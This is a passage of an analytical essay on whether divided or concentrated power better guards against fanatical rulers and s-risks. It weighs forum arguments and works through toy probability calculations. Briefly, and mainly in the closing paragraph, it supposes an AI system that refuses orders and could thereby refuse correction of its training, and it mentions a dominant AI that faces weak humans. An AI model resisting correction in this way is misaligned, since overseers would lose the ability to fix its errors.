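2. In a multipolar world, other powers would be able to stop him.
3. At least one of those powers would also be willing.
4. Therefore, in a multipolar world, he cannot torment people there for long.

Premise 2 needs evidence about technology, especially how hard it will be to invade a well-defended territory. Premise 3 needs evidence about the other rulers' values, and the histories of Stalin and Mao give reason for pessimism.

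A made-up example shows how much depends on these two premises. Suppose that each of ten equal powers has a 5 per cent chance of falling to fanatics, and that each of the other nine then has a 10 per cent chance of being able and willing to remove them. The chance that none of the nine does so is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, so fanatics would keep about 2 per cent of the world on average. Under a single government with the same 5 per cent chance of falling, they would keep 5 per cent on average. But if each neighbour has only a 1 per cent chance of acting, the ten-power figure rises to 4.6 per cent, and dividing power helps very little. The calculation also assumes that the neighbours decide independently, but governments often hold back because they see others doing so.

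### From many powers to many cultures

*A Requiem for the Rules-Based Order* (2023), an essay from the international ethics nonprofit Carnegie Council, infers diverse values from divided power. It argues that American dominance is giving way to a world with many centres of power, then asks for norms that would suit the "global cultural pluralism that polycentrism inevitably produces".

Having many centres of power does not guarantee many cultures. The world had many cultures in 1995, when the United States had no equal, and it would have fewer if there were ten great powers that each suppressed their minorities. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the ruling values become more diverse when power spreads from one state to several that already hold different values. The author's reason to expect this diversity to last is that a universal morality depends on enforcement, and nobody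 can enforce one on several strong powers at once. But each power can still enforce conformity at home.

The essay separately calls for "dialogue, tolerance, and consensus among all the major powers" and does not claim that having many powers is enough to keep the peace. It warns that war, perhaps nuclear, could follow if tolerance fails. It also urges Western governments to stop projecting a "Manichaean mentality" upon the world, which would weaken one of the three marks of fanaticism.

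However, this is tolerance between governments, in which the author wants major powers to recognise one another's rank regardless of their values and to stay out of one another's spheres of influence. Powers that followed this advice would probably threaten one another less. But if a fanatic ruled one of them, the others would have agreed in advance not to intervene to protect his subjects.

### One power or one creed as a cure for threats

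People who fear conflict more than tyranny may reason in the other direction:

1. Rival powers threaten one another.
2. A pluralistic world contains rival powers.
3. Therefore, we should end pluralism, either by making everyone's values uniform or by letting one power win.

In premise 2, "pluralistic" refers to divided power. Making values uniform would end value diversity but could leave power divided, since ten armed states could adopt the same religion and still threaten each other over land. Letting one power win would end the rivalry without making anyone's values more alike. The conclusion therefore presents two very different programmes as two ways of doing the same thing, when each needs its own argument.

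The argument for one power becomes valid if we write it like this:

1. A threat between powers requires at least two powers that can act independently.
2. A secure singleton would have no independent power within reach.
3. Ending threats between powers is worthwhile if it does not cause greater harm.
4. Creating a singleton, and living under it, would not cause greater harm.
5. Therefore, creating a secure singleton is worthwhile.

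Premise 4 is the one that needs evidence. Suppose that a world of several powers has a 2 per cent chance of producing an agential s-risk. Suppose also that the struggle for supremacy has a 1 per cent chance of producing one, and that the winner then has a 2 per cent chance of being cruel enough to cause one. Concentrating power would then raise the risk from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, even though it worked as promised against threats.

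The argument for one creed needs different premises:

1. Powers that want the same impartial outcome, agree about the facts and trust one another have no reason to make threats.
2. Some programme of persuasion would bring all powers to that point.
3. The programme would not cause greater harm.
4. Therefore, the programme would end threats without causing greater harm.

Premises 2 and 3 both need evidence. The programme would have to change what rulers want, but rulers can easily adopt the same slogans while each still wants to be in charge. If persuasion failed, the programme's supporters might turn to force. The outcome would also depend on which creed won, since everyone might come to agree that some group deserved to suffer.

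A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* made a similar argument. Comparing China with Europe, the commenter suggested that cultures with less fanatical ideologies have more and deadlier wars, because without a clear winner more people start their own cults and fight the rest. But for long periods China was one empire with several religious traditions, while medieval western Europe had many kingdoms and one church. The two regions differed in how power was divided as well as in what people believed, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these explains the difference in wars.

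### Dividing by ten

In a forum discussion of how seriously to take s-risks, one commenter suggested starting with the chance of a "multipolar takeoff", in which AI advances quickly and leaves several powerful actors in competition. The commenter thought the chance of an s-risk was probably about a tenth of that, but called this a "wild guess". Someone who put the chance of a multipolar takeoff at 70 per cent would therefore put the chance of an s-risk at 7 per cent.

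To see what the rule leaves out, let *m* be the chance of a multipolar outcome, *a* the chance of an s-risk if there are several powers, and *b* the chance if there is only one. The total risk is

m × a + (1 − m) × b.

The commenter set *a* at 0.1 and treated *b* as small, arguing that a conflict needs at least two sides and that humans would be too weak and uncoordinated to be much of an adversary for a dominant AI. That is a reason to expect few threats under one power, but not little cruelty. The commenter was also unsure about this and wondered whether to worry more about a single winner.

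| Chance of an s-risk under one power (*b*) | Total risk if *m* is 70% | Total risk if *m* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 13% | 12% |

Making a multipolar world more likely raises the risk if *b* is zero but lowers it if *b* is 20 per cent. Nor is *a* fixed, since ten AI systems with the same impartial aims would have much less reason to threaten one another than ten with opposed aims. This doesn't undermine the commenter's point that s-risks are likely enough to deserve attention, but it would matter a great deal to someone who used the rule to decide whether to help one side win.

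The forum post *Political economy and atrocity risk* comes closer to a real argument for one power. It describes a possible future in which the owners of technology rule like feudal lords, and warns that such a world "without a Padishah Emperor" (the supreme ruler in the *Dune* novels) would risk atrocities through proxy wars alone. But it counts the inequity within each lordship as a further problem, separate from the wars. An emperor could end the wars and still let every lord do as he pleased at home. One reader replied by recommending an article about stable totalitarianism, which might follow if the emperor were as bad as the lords.

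### The dispute over Genghis Khan

The longest dispute about power and values in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* began when a commenter argued that a magic wand against fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not a conqueror like Genghis Khan. One of the essay's authors replied that a wand would still be very good if it might have prevented or softened eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The author added that Genghis may also have had religious motives, since he came to believe that the god Tengri had given him a great destiny and treated anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy. Even so, the author argued, a pure conqueror has no reason to make people suffer forever, and others could bargain with him.

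The commenter was not persuaded that ideology drove Genghis's conquests, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. In the commenter's view, violence carried out in the name of an ideology would often kill just as many people without it. The commenter did blame ideology for some atrocities, such as Stalin's Great Purge, but saw wars of conquest as a constant of history and thought an imbalance of power made the worst of them possible. The Mongols had happened on an exceptionally effective way of fighting, and European colonisers had far better technology than the peoples they conquered. The commenter therefore proposed giving people the means to fight back against anyone stronger, whatever that person believed.

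The author thought this got the direction of the effect wrong. Costly wars become more likely when many actors have comparable power, whereas a much weaker side either submits or loses quickly. The author gave the years of American dominance after 1990 as an example and summed up the essay's position in two equations: "Power imbalance + liberal democratic norms = Pax Americana" and "Power imbalance + fanatical ideology = genocide". With superintelligent AI, the imbalance might be almost infinite, and the outcome would depend entirely on the values of the AI systems or of the people they obeyed.

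The commenter then argued more generally that even if we build something powerful and benevolent, its values may drift, and no mathematics can rule that out. We would therefore want to be able to influence it as it changes. But being able to influence a powerful thing that does not want our influence means having power over it. The commenter concluded that keeping the powerful benevolent and keeping power spread out are the same problem.

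A third participant worried about what we might lose by ending imbalances of power. The participant argued that Western conquest, and other countries' imitation of the West to avoid it, had spread analytic philosophy to far more people than it would otherwise have reached. Competition for power might also weed out harmful ideas. The participant called this process "overall terrible" but would not want to abolish it without a replacement. The first commenter answered that monopoly can cause stagnation too, and that competition probably works best when the imbalance is moderate.

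An objection to this defence of conquest appears in the comments on another post, *Democracy is worth it*. One commenter had once thought colonialism was justified but came to believe that winners cannot use their own values to justify violating other people's sovereignty. Another pointed out that most of the people who might have said the American experiment was not worth it were dead, along with their families. The example of analytic philosophy has the same weakness, because the people judging the result belong to the tradition that won. Cultures can also compete for followers without armies, so someone who values the competition does not have to defend the conquests.

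### What the powerful want now and who could correct them later

The author and the first commenter were partly counting different harms. The author meant wars with heavy losses, which a large imbalance of power may well prevent, while the commenter meant what strong peoples do to weak ones. Both could be right, because a conquest that is over quickly can still be followed by a century of forced labour. The Mongols tolerated many creeds but slaughtered cities that resisted, so we should not expect religious tolerance to make a ruler gentle.

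Much of the remaining dispute disappears if we ask separately what a powerful actor wants now and who could correct it later. The author was answering the first question and the commenter the second. Restraints on a cruel ruler's successors do not make him less dangerous now, and a kind ruler whom nobody can correct is safe only until his values change or someone replaces him.

History has many such replacements. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, a post about how hard-won power passes to others, recalls that Rome's long peace began to break down under the emperor Commodus, who cared more about gladiators than government. It also describes how the leaders of the French Revolution built a political machine that executed most of them within a decade, after which Napoleon took power and waged war across Europe. The original rulers did not have to change their minds in either case.

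How much correction matters depends on how often values change. Suppose that a government with good aims has a 1 per cent chance of turning cruel in any century. If nobody can ever reverse the change, the chance that it has turned cruel after 100 centuries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and over a long enough future cruelty is almost certain. If others have a 50 per cent chance of reversing the change in each century, the government will in the long run be cruel only

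0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2%

of the time. But people who can correct a cruel government may also be able to overthrow a kind one. If they add a further 5 per cent chance per century of replacing good aims with cruel ones, the figure rises to about 11 per cent. The commenter's case for spreading power therefore needs an assumption about the values of those who receive it, which is the author's subject.

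The author's case, in turn, depends on how stable values will be. If technology allowed a ruler to fix his values permanently, the future would be wonderful or terrible depending almost entirely on what those values were. If his values could still drift, even excellent starting values would be worth less the longer the future lasts.

Some people think that a ruler's present aims are a poor guide to what he would eventually choose. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers his coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what he would want if he knew more and had become wiser. It suggests that people expect him to want terrible things even then because they exaggerate the depravity of their political enemies. This optimism may be right about a man whose main concern is staying in power. The fanaticism essay suggests that it is less justified for fanatics, who may approve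 of their values even after reflection. A ruler with nobody above him can also decline to reflect.

People can have the power to correct someone without having a rival army. Doane, replying to the essay, argued that its most important claim was that AI which faithfully obeys its owner will not help if the owner is Stalin. On this view, we need a structure that keeps such people from using AI without accountability, because Stalin, Hitler and Mao all dismantled the institutions through which people could object. Elections and courts inside a single government could provide that accountability. The first commenter's call for power to be "spread out" could refer to such institutions or to many independent armies, and the author's warning about destructive wars applies only to the armies.

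However, a government can be answerable to its own voters and still be almost impossible for its foreign victims to correct, since they cannot vote in its elections. In the replies to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on another forum, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology recalled the massacre of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged. The post's author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility and blamed fanatical anti-communism, but added that liberal democracies can correct themselves and that the American government eventually released the relevant documents. This came far too late for the people killed, who had never had any say over American policy.

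Correction may also become harder if people disagree more about ends. Althaus suggests that in a world of abundance, politics may be less about how to create jobs or lower prices and more about what people ultimately value. Evidence can show that a policy has failed to create jobs, but it is much less likely to persuade someone that heretics do not deserve to suffer.

The two sides could agree on both questions and still disagree about how likely values are to drift, whether those correcting the ruler would be better than the ruler, and whether power can be spread without starting a war. These disagreements are about facts and forecasts, and neither side has to deny that values and power both matter.

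### What each measure would change

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours a wide range of measures against fanatics. These measures work on different things, and one that makes fanatics less dangerous may make conflict between powers more dangerous, or the reverse.

| Measure | What it changes directly | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting tolerance | How people treat creeds they reject | The number of creeds and who rules |
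| Reducing polarization | How large or hostile the main groups are | The number of independent powers |
| Preventing coups | Whether a small group can seize a state | The aims of those already in office |
| Export controls on AI chips | Which countries can build powerful AI | What any of those countries wants |
| International cooperation | How powers deal with one another | Their strength and most of their aims |

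Tolerance makes it easier for rivals to live together, but according to the essay, people can exploit a completely inclusive system to dismantle it. For example, tolerant delegates drafting a charter for the future might give every faction an equal vote to avoid a conflict, and fanatics could then have enough votes to block a ban on cruelty.

One way to reduce polarization is to replace two hostile parties with several. The essay's notes quote the political scientist Lee Drutman, who argues that extremism grows out of two-sided contests and recommends proportional representation, under which a party's share of seats matches its share of votes. This might well calm an evenly divided country, but it also lets small fanatical parties into parliament. Weimar Germany had a very pure form of proportional representation, and in 1928 the Nazis won 12 seats with 2.6 per cent of the vote. West Germany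 later required parties to win 5 per cent, which keeps most of the benefit of proportional representation and gives some protection against fanatical parties.

Rules against coups protect whoever is already in power. In April 1974, army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Portugal, and the country held free elections a year later. If the army had relied on AI systems that refused to take part in any coup, the dictatorship might have survived. So it matters a great deal whether a country installs such systems before or after it stops being a democracy.

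Export controls are meant to keep powerful AI away from dangerous governments. The essay remains optimistic about them. It acknowledges that the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with leading American models despite the controls, but cites remarks by DeepSeek's founder as evidence that a shortage of chips still held the company back. If controls turned two equal powers into one with 80 per cent of the world's AI and one with 20 per cent, the concentration of power, C, would rise from 0.5 to 0.68. That would help if the stronger power stayed liberal. But the weaker one might attack before it fell further behind, and if fanatics later took over the stronger one, they would control 80 per cent of the world's AI.

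International cooperation can reduce threats between powers while helping a fanatic against everyone else. After signing a pact with Germany in 1939, the Soviet Union supplied it with grain and oil, which helped Hitler fight in western Europe. Peaceful relations can also affect who holds power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who argued that revolutions often require state collapse as well as popular discontent, and that failure against foreign rivals can cause that collapse. Peace might therefore have prevented the Bolsheviks from taking power in 1917, but it could equally help a fanatical government stay in power today.

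The proposal to make AI systems less fanatical is harder to classify, because a system that refuses a cruel order acts on its own values but also checks the power of the person who gave the order. One forum writer thinks values would drift less in AI trained to be moral than in powerful humans with obedient AI, because power corrupts people. That is plausible, but a system that could refuse any order could also refuse to let anyone correct a mistake in its training.
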